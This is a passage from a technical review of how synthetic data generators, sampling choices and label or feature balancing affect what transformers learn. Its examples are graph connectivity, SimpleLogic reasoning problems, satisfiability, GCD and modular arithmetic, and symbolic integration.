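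During training, the heuristic channel grows or shrinks depending on the balance between two sums. Let s be the amount by which strengthening the channel raises the score of a given pair, and let q be the probability that the model currently gives to that pair being connected. Leaving out a constant factor, the push against the channel is

(sum of s over unconnected pairs) − (sum of s × (1 − q)/q over connected pairs)

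The heuristic channel shrinks if the result is positive and grows if it is negative. A connected pair has a weight of about 0.01 in the second sum when the model gives it a probability of 99%, and a weight of 99 when the probability is 1%. The algorithmic channel can't raise the score of a connected pair whose nodes are too far apart, so the pair's weight stays high until the heuristic channel raises the score. If s is the same for every pair, one connected pair with a probability of 1% cancels out the penalty from 99 unconnected pairs.

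When the whole graph is connected, the first sum is zero, so a connected graph that is too large for the algorithm always strengthens the heuristic. In the terms used for leap years, such a graph is a difficult input but not a conflict case, because "connected" is the right answer for every pair. The conflict cases are graphs with well-connected nodes in separate groups.

Both channels grow at first, because the model's predictions are still uncertain for even the easiest connected pairs. In a one-layer model trained on eight-node graphs, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. The heuristic channel then shrank but didn't disappear while the data included graphs beyond the model's capacity.

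### Training only on graphs within capacity

The analysis suggests leaving those graphs out of the training data. When Ye and colleagues did so for the one-layer model, the algorithmic channel came to account for nearly all of the total squared size of its weights. This is direct evidence that the mechanism changed, because they measured the two channels in the weights themselves.

They then trained the standard two-layer transformer again, using only random graphs with a diameter of nine or less. It now generalised to the two-chain graphs and did better on two cliques. The weights of a standard transformer don't divide as neatly into two channels, and Ye and colleagues did not repeat the measurement on this model, so the evidence that it changed is its behaviour on those tests.

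For a one-layer model, which has a capacity of three, removing graphs with a diameter above three worked best. When Ye and colleagues removed every graph with a diameter above two, the model learned to handle short test chains but failed on longer ones that were still within its capacity. When they allowed diameters up to four, it struggled with both. A small number of graphs beyond capacity did no harm, however. Models still got all the two-chain tests right as long as the algorithmic channel made up more than about 90% of the weights.

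### When a difficult graph helps

The two studies are compatible because they define difficult graphs differently. The longest search in the balanced data takes 20 steps, and six layers of path merging can cover up to 32, so the graphs that Saparov and colleagues added were rare but solvable. Ye and colleagues removed graphs that the algorithm could not solve at their model's depth. Their results also support including difficult graphs up to that limit, since the one-layer model needed graphs with a diameter of exactly three.

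A designer could reasonably infer from this that training graphs should reach the model's capacity but not exceed it, though neither study fully tested this. A direct test would be to train a shallow model on the balanced search data, with lookaheads longer than it can handle, and check whether its accuracy on shorter ones drops. The two tasks also differ in more than difficulty, since search requires finding the next step towards a goal known to be reachable, while connectivity requires judging every pair of nodes in a graph that may have several separate parts.

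Removing the difficult graphs may not be the only solution. The proof that graphs beyond capacity strengthen the heuristic covers only connected graphs, where the heuristic is right. A graph made of two very long chains is also beyond capacity, but it contains many unconnected pairs, which weaken the heuristic. Whether such a graph weakens the heuristic overall depends on the graph and on how far training has progressed. A designer might therefore be able to keep some long paths by balancing the data so that the number of edges no longer predicts the answer, though Ye and colleagues did not try this.

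### What the proofs assume

The result about training rests on stronger assumptions than the capacity limit does. It assumes that the weights are never negative and already have the two-channel form. Trained models came close to that form without being constrained to it, which makes the assumption plausible. The proof that the heuristic channel disappears also assumes that the penalty from unconnected pairs exceeds the reward from connected ones, which is most of what one would want to prove. The account of which graphs contribute to the penalty and which to the reward is more useful. The simplified model also lacks the components that process each position separately, so much of the practical argument depends on the experiment with the standard transformer.

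Work on a related design suggests that the boundary is less sharp than "within capacity" implies. A looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, and its user can change the number of repetitions after training. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, proved that on the connectivity task, under similar symmetry assumptions, training such a model with K loops comes down to choosing one number:

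γ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3^K − 1))

Here δ is the error that remains after K loops of correct propagation, and κ is one less than the average number of separate groups in a graph. If δ is zero, γ is 1 and the layer only passes on information about connections. Otherwise γ is below 1, and every loop also pushes the output slightly towards treating all nodes as connected.

Yang and colleagues trained a model with three loops on sets of four-node paths and then tested it on two paths of 16 nodes. It got every pair right with six loops, but missed real connections with too few and created false ones with too many. Three loops can cover 27 steps, far more than a four-node path requires. But the training target was an exact number for each pair instead of a yes or no, so the model still had a small error on these easy graphs, and repeating the layer amplified the resulting bias.

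Breaking a search into small steps is another way to keep every example within the model's capacity. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a two-layer transformer can learn to explore a graph one node at a time, backtracking at dead ends, and that what it learns carries over to every graph with the same number of nodes. The training data was a single graph with its nodes relabelled at random. Such a narrow generator would normally encourage shortcuts, but the model had little room to learn them because the first layer and much of the second were fixed. With the symmetric starting values used in the proof, training adjusted only eight numbers.

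The gaps in this generator still slowed the model's learning. Ma and Sojoudi tested the model on 64,325 situations from 300 random graphs. The last ones it got right involved a node with an edge back to the node the search had just come from. The training graph has no such edge. The model needed about 500 times as much training for these situations as for all the others. The proof doesn't contradict the trouble that Saparov and colleagues had with step-by-step search on larger graphs, since their models had to learn every layer from random starting values.

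### One fixed graph, learned pair by pair

Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, used one fixed directed graph per experiment and never gave it to the model as input. Each training example named two of the graph's nodes and stated whether the first leads to the second. The model had to infer the answers for pairs left out of training.

Roy and Saparov compared grids, in which edges lead only right or up, with sets of separate chains. On a grid of 100 nodes, the model was almost always right about new pairs. Its accuracy was about 80% with 100 nodes in ten chains and about 60% with 50 nodes in ten chains. Larger models did better on grids but not on chains. Roy and Saparov attribute the difference to the number of coordinates needed to represent each graph. On a flat grid, one node leads to another exactly when neither of its two coordinates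 is larger than the other node's, so a model can compare positions without following any path. They argue that separate chains are harder to represent with a few coordinates.

That explanation can't be complete, because two coordinates are enough for any number of chains. For example, the nodes of the first chain can have positions (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and those of the second (3, −3), (4, −2) and (5, −1). Both coordinates rise from each node to the next within a chain, while a node in the second chain always has a higher first coordinate and a lower second coordinate than a node in the first. The same comparison therefore gives the right answer for every pair.

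The number of examples is a more likely cause. A ten-by-ten grid has 2,925 connected pairs, while ten chains of ten nodes have only 450. Ten chains of five nodes have only 60 connected pairs more than one step apart, and Roy and Saparov set aside 40 of these for testing, which left 20 for training. When they kept ten chains but increased the total to 200 nodes or more, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The longest path grew from 4 steps in the smallest ten-chain graphs to 79 in the largest, which made the task much more difficult by the measure used in the other studies. But a model that compares positions doesn't follow paths, so longer chains mainly give it more examples to learn the positions from.

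## Logic problems from two samplers

Combining "all pandas are bears" with "all bears are furry" is a graph search because each rule needs only one fact. Many rules need several at once, such as "if Alice is kind and generous, then Alice is helpful". In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used problems with such rules for an early test of whether a transformer can learn logical reasoning from generated examples. They tested BERT, a 12-layer transformer from Google that developers often trained further to classify text. They wrote two generators that could each produce every problem in the task, yet a model trained on problems from one did badly on problems from the other.

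### The SimpleLogic task

Each problem in their task, SimpleLogic, consists of facts, rules and a query, all about a person called Alice. A fact gives her an adjective, such as "shiny". A rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion. The query names an adjective, and the label is "true" if the facts and rules prove that it applies to Alice and "false" otherwise. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150. It has at least one fact, and at most four times as many rules as adjectives. Knowing what the adjectives mean doesn't help, because they serve only as names.

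The intended rule is forward chaining, which starts from the facts, finds every rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. The depth of a true query is the number of steps in its shortest proof. For a false query, it is how far a solver has to trace the possible proofs before they all fail. Depths range from 0 to 6.

Zhang and colleagues calculated that if a sampler gave every possible problem the same probability, over 99.99% of the training problems would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules, the maximum for both, because large problems vastly outnumber small ones. With 30 adjectives there are 122,670 possible rules, so there are 122,670 ways to extend a list of 119 rules to 120.

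### Rules first or labels first

The rule-first sampler picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules at random, with every value in the allowed range equally likely. It then generates random facts and rules, picks a random query and works out the label by forward chaining. The label-first sampler first labels each adjective true or false, then generates only rules that agree with those labels.

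Suppose there are six adjectives, A to F. The rule-first sampler might draw B and C as facts, along with three rules: "if A and B, then D", "if B, then E" and "if B and C, then F". Forward chaining then proves E and F. Nothing proves A, so A is false, the first rule never applies, and D is false too.

The label-first sampler could produce the same problem by first marking B, C, E and F as true and A and D as false. It then makes B and C facts and gives E and F one rule each, so that both can be proved. It can add "if A and B, then D" because A is false, but it can't add "if B and C, then D" because that would prove D, which it has already marked as false.

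Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each sampler, 80,000 for every depth, and held some back for testing. They trained one BERT model on each set and a third on a mixture of both. The table gives accuracy in percent at each depth.

| Training data | Test data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
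| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered label-first | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

At depth 6, the model trained on rule-first data scored 95.5% on rule-first problems and 57.3% on label-first problems. It did well on both kinds up to depth 2, so it may have learned to apply rules for a few steps and then use a cruder method.

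The model trained on label-first data can't have learned even that much, because its accuracy on rule-first problems was only 66.9% at depth 1. Its accuracy was lowest at depth 2 and then rose, but it should have kept falling with depth if the amount of computation had been the obstacle.

The mixture's apparent fix did not hold when Zhang and colleagues altered the label-first sampler to provide more alternative proofs. Accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%, even though an extra proof doesn't change the right answer. They found no sign that adding more samplers to the mixture would eventually produce a model that reasons correctly.

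### A BERT built by hand

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether BERT had enough layers for the task. They set its weights by hand to carry out forward chaining, and this version solved every problem up to depth 10.

Its first layer turns the text into a list of rules, and each later layer performs one step of reasoning. In each of these later layers, three attention heads, one for each possible condition of a rule, check whether that condition has already been proved. Each head outputs a number between 0.8 and 1 if it has and between 0 and 0.2 if not. The layer's feed-forward network then adds the three numbers. The sum is at least 2.4 if all three conditions have been proved and at most 2.2 otherwise. The layer marks the conclusion as proved if the sum is at least 2.4 and as unproved if it is 2.3 or less. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true.

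The model therefore had enough capacity, unlike those in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, so limited capacity was no reason to leave out the deepest problems. However, the construction doesn't show that training could find these weights.

### Balancing the number of rules

Zhang and colleagues suspected that BERT was relying on statistical patterns in the problems, the simplest of which is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make new statements provable and never invalidates an existing proof, so queries in problems with many rules are more likely to be true. In the rule-first data, 49.9% of the queries were true in problems with 38 rules, and 92.7% in problems with 80. A model could score well on the longer problems by counting the rules without using their content.

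Feature balancing removes this clue by making true and false equally common for every number of rules. Discarding surplus problems with the more common label would achieve this, but the model would then rarely see long problems. Of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, only about 170 had the label "false", so balancing them leaves 339. Nearly all of the 6,860 problems with 38 rules can stay. Problems with 38 rules would therefore go from three times as common as those with 80 to 20 times as common.

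To keep the original coverage, the designer has to generate more problems before discarding any. If a share p of the problems with a given number of rules have the more common label, balancing keeps 2(1 − p) of them. Replacing the rest requires

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems as before. For 80 rules, k is about 6.8. The number of rules with the most uneven labels determines k for the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues balanced problems with up to 80 rules, which covered 90% of the data. They had to generate 5.6 million problems, ten times the original number, which took 20 hours on a 40-core processor. Going up to 110 rules would have taken over 100 times the original number.

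Balancing raised accuracy on label-first problems from 75.0% to 81.3% at depth 5 and from 57.3% to 68.1% at depth 6. The new model was also slightly better on ordinary rule-first problems at depth 6 (97.0%, up from 95.5%), even though counting the rules still worked there.

The original model's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% on ordinary problems to 88.3% on balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop. That reliance probably explains most of the drop, but the model trained on balanced data also did worse on balanced problems (94.4%, down from 97.0%), so the problems left after balancing may be somewhat harder. The evidence, which comes entirely from the models' answers, suggests that balancing made BERT rely less on one clue, but not that BERT had learned forward chaining, since the model still got almost a third of the deepest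 label-first problems wrong.

### The cost of balancing several features

The number of facts also helps predict the label. The average rule length does too, because a rule with more conditions is less likely to apply. Combining these features makes the label even easier to predict. In rule-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of queries are true. This share rises to 97.5% when the average rule length is also between 2.65 and 2.75 (counting facts as rules of length one), and to 99.1% when there are also exactly 58 rules.

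By the same formula, balancing these groups takes about 5.5, 20 and 55.6 times as much data. Each figure covers only one combination of values, and others may be more uneven. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing many such features together is computationally infeasible. (With human-written text the problem is worse, because people have to write the replacements.)

This takes a lot of computation because most of the generated problems are thrown away. A sampler that chose the label and the features together could avoid much of this waste, but it would still have to produce problems that fit the choice without introducing new clues. The label-first sampler chooses labels in advance, and all three features still predict the label in its data. A designer also can't balance every combination of features, because the facts, rules and query together determine the answer. Some combination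 will always predict the label, so the designer has to decide which ones a model should not be able to use.

### Making chosen variables uniform

Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, had already tried a related remedy on models that write or run small programs. The designer lists the variables that matter, such as a program's length, and makes every value of them about equally common. Where the sampler can't do this directly, a filter keeps each example with a probability of

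(share of the rarest value + ε) / (share of this example's value + ε)

If one value makes up 40% of the data and the rarest makes up 2%, the filter with ε set to zero keeps one in 20 examples of the common value and every example of the rarest. A larger ε discards fewer examples but leaves the data less even.

The main test used Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid of walls and markers. The model is given five pairs of grids, each showing a grid before and after a program runs, and must write the program. A model trained on existing data scored 73.5% on the original test set but 27.9% on the same programs with more varied grids. On grids crowded with large piles of markers, its accuracy was close to zero, while a model trained on varied grids reached 69%.

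The gains were less clear on 36 programming exercises written for students. The model trained on varied grids solved seven, compared with four for the original. When Shin and colleagues also varied the number of example grids in training, the varied-grid model solved 11 and the original solved 12.

The original model did worst on some of the simplest programs. In the original test set, it got 99.2% of the programs without loops or conditions right. On new programs, it got only 16% of those with a single action right and 73% of those with eight. The training set had contained no single-action programs, and every program in it included at least one step forward. Adding short programs to the training data raised accuracy at every length, but only to 20% for single actions.

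Making a variable uniform is different from balancing it. The rule-first sampler gives every allowed number of rules the same probability, but the number of rules still predicts the label. A designer may need both uniform sampling, to fill gaps in coverage, and feature balancing, to break the link between a feature and the label.

Both also depend on someone thinking of the right features. Suh and Timen (2020) found in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* that existing ways to correct the data were not enough for other program-writing models. They got better results by generating the data adversarially.

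### Sampling where random problems are hardest

A third remedy is to choose a region of the problem space instead of listing features. In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2021) gave models a set of rules and asked whether all of them could hold at once. They generated the rules, such as "If carrot and not steak then apples", from random logical formulas.

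A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false values makes every rule hold. Almost all random formulas with few rules per variable are satisfiable, and almost none with many rules per variable are. About half are satisfiable in a narrow region in between, where standard solving programs need the most search. For large formulas with three variables per rule, this region is at around 4.3 rules per variable.

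Richardson and Sabharwal compared three training sets of ten-variable problems. One came mainly from the critical region, another from a wide range of ratios and the third from the two easy extremes. On hard problems with five to ten variables, models scored 86.4% when trained on the critical region, 78.7% on the wide range and 77.1% on the extremes. The critical region also gave the best results on easy problems, with 92.4% compared with 89.7% for the wide range and 88.4% for the extremes. The wide range beat the extremes by less than two percentage points on both hard and easy problems.

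Models trained on RuleTaker, an existing set of generated logic problems, scored 97.5% and 98.7% on ordinary RuleTaker problems but only 57.7% and 59.6% on new ones sampled from hard formulas. A standard solver could solve at least half of the ordinary problems without trial and error.

Problems sampled from the critical region require more search, and their ratio of rules to variables no longer predicts the answer, since both answers are about equally common there. The second change is a form of feature balancing. Because the two changes occur together, the experiment can't show which one helped.

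There is some evidence that search matters less to language models than to solvers. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) compared two families of formulas with nearly the same ratio. At the largest sizes, one family made a solver backtrack over ten times as often as the other. Language models were 1.7 percentage points less accurate on that family overall, a difference well within chance. Some models were more accurate on it. But what makes a formula hard to answer may differ from what makes it useful for training.

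Even when trained on data from the critical region, the models did not learn a method that works for problems of every size. The best model, trained on problems with 5 to 12 variables, scored 80.7% on hard problems with 20 variables and 51.8% on hard problems with 50.

### Newer language models

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering can solve problems like those in SimpleLogic much more reliably. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) tested models on new problems based on the SimpleLogic design, with depths of up to 11. OpenAI's GPT-5 got all of them right, even when random strings replaced the adjectives. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with ordinary adjectives but about 65% with random strings, although the adjectives carry no useful information. Four small models that Roy and colleagues trained on problems up to depth 7 scored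 between 71% and 76% with ordinary adjectives, and their accuracy fell towards 50% on the deepest problems.

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between models. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was almost perfect on Horn satisfiability, which involves the kind of rule SimpleLogic uses. On random formulas from the critical region, with at most ten variables, the other models found a correct solution only about 10% of the time, while R1 did far better. The other models did best when a formula had many solutions, which makes guessing easier, but the number of solutions hardly affected R1. In its written reasoning, R1 tried values, hit contradictions and went back.

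Satisfiability tests can hide a shortcut when most of the formulas have the same answer. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, found that many of the 12 models they tested called almost everything satisfiable and still got high scores. So they built pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only when a model got both right. A model that always answers "satisfiable" scores 50% when these formulas are graded separately, but zero when they are graded in pairs. GPT-5 did well on small formulas and got worse as the number of variables grew.

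Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JustLogic*, looked for shortcuts in their own generator. Its problems ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given a paragraph. The generator takes uncertain statements from outside the paragraph, so their words rarely appear in it. A program that checks for shared words and negating phrases, but does no logic, scored 71.8%. With access to the generator's record of which sentence was which, it scored 79.6%, higher than seven of the ten language models tested.

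GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 83.2% on problems where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and the accuracy of Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, fell from 64.6% to 49.1%. These drops don't establish that the models relied on the shortcut. Llama scored only 47.6% on all the true and false statements, including those where the shortcut works, and its main weakness was answering "uncertain" too often. Chen and colleagues also had not trained these models on JustLogic problems, so the generator could not have taught them the shortcut.

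None of these studies repeats the original experiment by training a reasoning model on one sampler and testing it on another. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) comes closer. It trained small transformers on chains of links, rewarding only the final answer. When the training data included enough simple problems, the models learned to follow the chain step by step and solved every test problem, including ones more complex than any in training. The tests varied the complexity of the problems but not the kind of chain, so they don't show how such a model would handle a change like the one from rule-first to label-first data.

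## Computer-generated mathematics: balanced answers and reversed problems

Mathematics is well suited to generated data because a program can often compute or check the answers exactly. The designer still has to decide how often each answer should occur, and whether to start from a random problem or from a random solution. Researchers have measured the effects of both choices, mostly on small transformers trained from scratch.

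### Why random pairs have tiny common divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 8 and 12 is 4. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to compute the GCD. The simplest generator draws both numbers at random from 1 to a million.

A random number is divisible by k with a probability of 1/k, so two random numbers are both divisible by k with a probability of 1/k². Their GCD is exactly k if, after dividing both by k, no number above 1 divides both results. The probability of that is 6/π², or about 0.608. Therefore

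P(GCD = k) = 6/(π²k²)

This gives 60.8% for k = 1, 15.2% for k = 2 and 0.61% for k = 10. Only about 6% of pairs have a GCD above 10, and a GCD of 100 occurs about 18 times in 300,000 pairs. A model that always answers 1 would score almost 61%.

Charton therefore used two tests. One uses random pairs like those in training. The other uses about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100 and counts how many of these GCDs the model has learned.

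### A list of learned divisors

With numbers written in base 10, the model got 84.7% of random pairs right but had learned only 13 of the 100 GCDs. It behaved as if it had a list of divisors and always gave the largest one that divides both numbers. Up to 100, the list was 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100.

For example, the GCD of 120 and 168 is 24, but the only numbers on the list that divide both are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the model answers 8. Every pair whose GCD is missing from the list is a conflict case.

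The listed numbers have no prime factors except 2 and 5, which are also the prime factors of 10. The last few digits of a number show whether it is divisible by one of these, while divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits. The list changed with the number base, as expected if the model relied on final digits. The model learned 38 GCDs in base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, but only 1 and 31 in base 31, which is prime. Model size hardly mattered. In base 30, a model with under 300,000 parameters scored 93.3% on random pairs and one with 714 million scored 93.4%.

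The rule also accounts for the model's score in base 10. Adding up 6/(π²k²) over the divisors it had learned gives 84.3%, close to the measured 84.7%. Charton calculated 88.6% for a model that knows every product of 2s and 5s, and suggested that models score below such figures because they have not learned some of the powers. But the formula he used is wrong for bases with more than one prime factor. The correct figure is 84.4%, and the measured score is not below it.

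Models sometimes learned more GCDs with longer training. In base 1000, the model learned 13 GCDs, and then the loss stayed flat for about 100 epochs (of 300,000 examples each). The model then learned to recognise multiples of 3 within a few epochs, which soon brought the total to 22. Charton compares this to a sieve, in which each new prime splits the existing groups of pairs into multiples and non-multiples.

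Charton inferred this mechanism from the model's inputs and outputs alone. Reading the activations would not have been enough to establish the mechanism without causal tests. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) makes this point about a transformer trained to extract a chosen digit of a number in a given base.

### Changing the numbers and changing the answers

Uniform sampling produces few small numbers, since 90% of the numbers up to a million are above 100,000. Charton tried a log-uniform distribution instead, which makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. Both numbers are then below 100 in 11% of pairs. This isn't class balancing, because it doesn't make large GCDs more common.

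Other generators changed how often each GCD occurs. With log-uniform GCDs, the probability of k is proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k², which gives a GCD of 1 about 19% of the time and a GCD of 10 about 2% of the time. With uniform GCDs, every value from 1 to 100 is equally common, so the classes are fully balanced. The table gives the best results for each generator, all measured on the same kind of test pairs.

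| Training pairs | GCDs learned, base 10 | Accuracy on random pairs, base 10 | Most GCDs learned in any base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform numbers | 13 | 84.7% | 38 |
| Log-uniform numbers | 48 | 97.6% | 73 |
| Log-uniform numbers and GCDs | 65 | 94.3% | 91 |
| Uniform numbers and GCDs | 10, rising to 17 | Swings between about 4% and 81% | 99 |

In base 10, changing the distribution of the input numbers produced the biggest gain. The model went well beyond the old list of divisors, even though that list would score about as well on the new training data as on the old. Changing the distribution of the answers alone, by using log-uniform GCDs with uniform input numbers, raised the total only from 13 to 14.

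Charton suggests that small pairs help because the model can memorise them before it learns harder ones, much as children memorise multiplication tables. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024) gives this some support, since repeating a small, randomly chosen set of examples during training made models learn GCDs faster and made them more accurate at modular multiplication. Log-uniform sampling also repeats small pairs often, so part of its benefit may come from the repetition rather than from the pairs being easy.

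Making the GCDs log-uniform as well raised the number of GCDs learned but lowered accuracy on random pairs from 97.6% to 94.3%. Both can happen at once because most random pairs have a GCD of 1. In base 2, the same change left too few examples with a GCD of 1, and accuracy on random pairs fell to 16.5%.

### Why equal classes made the answers erratic

With uniform GCDs, the base-10 model scored 81% on random pairs after epoch 266, 6% after epoch 267 and 4% after epoch 268. The number of GCDs it got right barely changed, at 14, 14 and 15, but about half of them were different each time.

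The model was still sorting pairs into the same kind of groups. One group contains all pairs whose GCD is divisible by neither 2 nor 5, such as those with a GCD of 1, 3, 7 or 9. The model couldn't distinguish between these pairs, so it gave them all the same answer. Over five epochs that answer was 1, then mostly 19, then 73, 7 and 13.

When the model trains on random pairs, 84% of the pairs in this group have a GCD of 1, so answering 1 is by far the best guess. With log-uniform GCDs, 40% do, still about three times the share of any other number. With uniform GCDs, the group contains 40 equally common values, each with a share of 2.5%, so no guess is better than another, and small changes during training can change which one the model gives. Any of these answers is correct for one GCD, so the number of GCDs the model gets right stays steady. However, its accuracy on random pairs jumps by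 61 percentage points whenever the answer is 1.

Balancing the answers made the shortcut score badly, but it also removed the imbalance that had made the smallest number in each group the natural answer. Charton argues that the sieve needs this imbalance because it also makes the model learn primes roughly in order.

A model with less orderly answers was not always less capable. In base 1000, the model trained on uniform GCDs at one stage gave 18 different answers for a single group. It then learned individual GCDs, starting with the largest, and had learned 95 of the 100 by epoch 740. It was weakest on the smallest GCDs and got a GCD of 1 right only 43% of the time. Its errors on pairs with a GCD of 1 would alone make it wrong on about 35% of random pairs.

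Milder balancing had mixed results. When Charton gave only 5% of the training pairs uniformly distributed GCDs, the base-30 model learned 27 GCDs in 175 epochs instead of 660 epochs. In base 1000, the same change reduced the number of GCDs learned from 22 to 15.

### Later experiments with arithmetic

Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, tried similar samplers on another task. Their model had to raise one number to the power of another, divide the result by a third number of at most 100, and give the remainder. A remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so small remainders are more common. In the test set, both the numbers and the remainders were uniformly distributed.

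| Training numbers | Remainders as they fall | Uniform remainders |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 13.2% | 28.1% |
| Log-uniform | 80.4% | 79.2% |

Correcting the imbalance in the answers directly only brought accuracy to 28.1%, so this correction can't be the main reason log-uniform numbers help, although Africa and colleagues explain the gain that way. As with GCDs, the choice of numbers mattered more than the balance of answers.

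They also used activation patching to study a model trained on log-uniform numbers. They found that attention heads in the last decoder layer were enough for full accuracy on problems where the power is smaller than the third number, so that no division is needed. This result covers a narrow set of problems, and it can't show whether the sampler changed the mechanism, because they did not compare models trained with different samplers.

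Rebalancing can also stop a model from learning altogether. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) used a calculation based on the Collatz sequence. The calculation starts with an odd number n and repeatedly replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves until the result is odd. Starting from 7, the first loop takes three steps (11, 17, 26) and the second takes one (13). Half of all odd numbers need one step in the first loop, a quarter need two, and so on.

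Models learned the numbers with short loops first. In over 90% of their errors, they did the arithmetic correctly but with the wrong number of steps, usually the largest number they had learned so far. To give models more examples with long loops, Charton and Narayanan made every first-loop length from 1 to 16 equally common in the training data, then tested the models on ordinary numbers. Accuracy in base 33 fell from 89.1% to zero, and almost every other odd base also ended up near zero. Results in even bases were mixed. Accuracy rose from 99.7% to 100% in base 24 but fell from 89.5% to 49.3% in base 50.

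The difference between the training and test distributions can't explain the collapse, because half of the test numbers need only one step in the first loop and the models failed on those too. Charton and Narayanan suggest that, at least in odd bases, models need the natural imbalance to learn the pattern. This fits the GCD results, where skewed data gave the model a common case to learn first.

Plain uniform sampling also underrepresents some problems. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained models to add two, three or four random numbers below 1,000, then tested them on sums that such sampling rarely produces, including those with the largest possible carry in every column. Models with over 97% in-distribution accuracy generally handled these sums, but they did worse as the number of terms grew.

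### Starting from the solution

Many problems are hard to solve but easy to construct from a solution. Label-first sampling of logic problems relies on this, as does much of the data used to train models on advanced mathematics. *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019) applied it to integration, the task of finding a function whose derivative is a given function. Integrating can be very hard, and some functions have no integral that can be written in standard form, but differentiating is routine.

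They compared three generators. The forward generator creates a random function and tries to integrate it with SymPy, a computer algebra program, discarding the function if SymPy fails. The backward generator creates a random function, differentiates it, and uses the derivative as the problem and the original function as the answer. The third generator uses integration by parts to derive new integrals from known ones. For example, the integral of x cos x is x sin x minus the integral of sin x, so a generator that already has the second integral can get the first by subtraction.

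The forward generator can only supply problems that SymPy can solve. The backward generator doesn't have that limit, but it rarely produces simple problems with long answers. For example, the integral of x³ sin x contains 15 operations, so the backward generator is very unlikely to produce it as a random function. On average, backward problems have 70 symbols and their answers have 21, while forward problems have 19 and their answers have 50.

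The table gives accuracy in percent. Each model could output 50 answers per problem, and Lample and Charton counted a problem as solved if any of them was correct.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

A model that solved almost all problems generated in one direction failed on most problems generated in the other. Lample and Charton conclude that the backward-trained model had learned that integration makes expressions shorter, which is usually true in its training data but usually false in forward data. Unlike counting brackets, this is a misleading expectation about answers rather than a complete rule for finding them.

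The evidence for this explanation is again indirect, because the two datasets differ in problem length, answer length and the kinds of function they contain, and no experiment changed one of these alone. The forward-trained model's 88.9% on by-parts problems fits the length explanation, but these problems average 17.5 symbols, so the model may simply do well on short problems.

The choice of generator also affects comparisons with other software. On 500 backward problems, Lample and Charton's model solved 99.6%, and Mathematica, with a 30-second limit, solved 84.0%. Forward problems would also have been an unfair test, because a computer algebra program had already solved all of them. According to *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023), these generators also produce training and test expressions that are far too similar, which could inflate even the in-distribution scores.

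Developers still use both directions. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) combines them to make training data for a language model, using the backward direction to guarantee correct answers and keep difficult problems.

### Building a stable system around its certificate

Backward generation is most useful where nobody has a general way to find solutions. *Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) used it for systems of equations that describe how quantities change over time. A system is stable if it stays near its resting point whenever it starts close enough. Finding a Lyapunov function is enough to prove stability. Such a function is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases as the system moves. It is like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

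For the system in which x changes at the rate −x, the function V = x² works because its rate of change, 2x × (−x) = −2x², is never positive. No general method exists for finding such functions.

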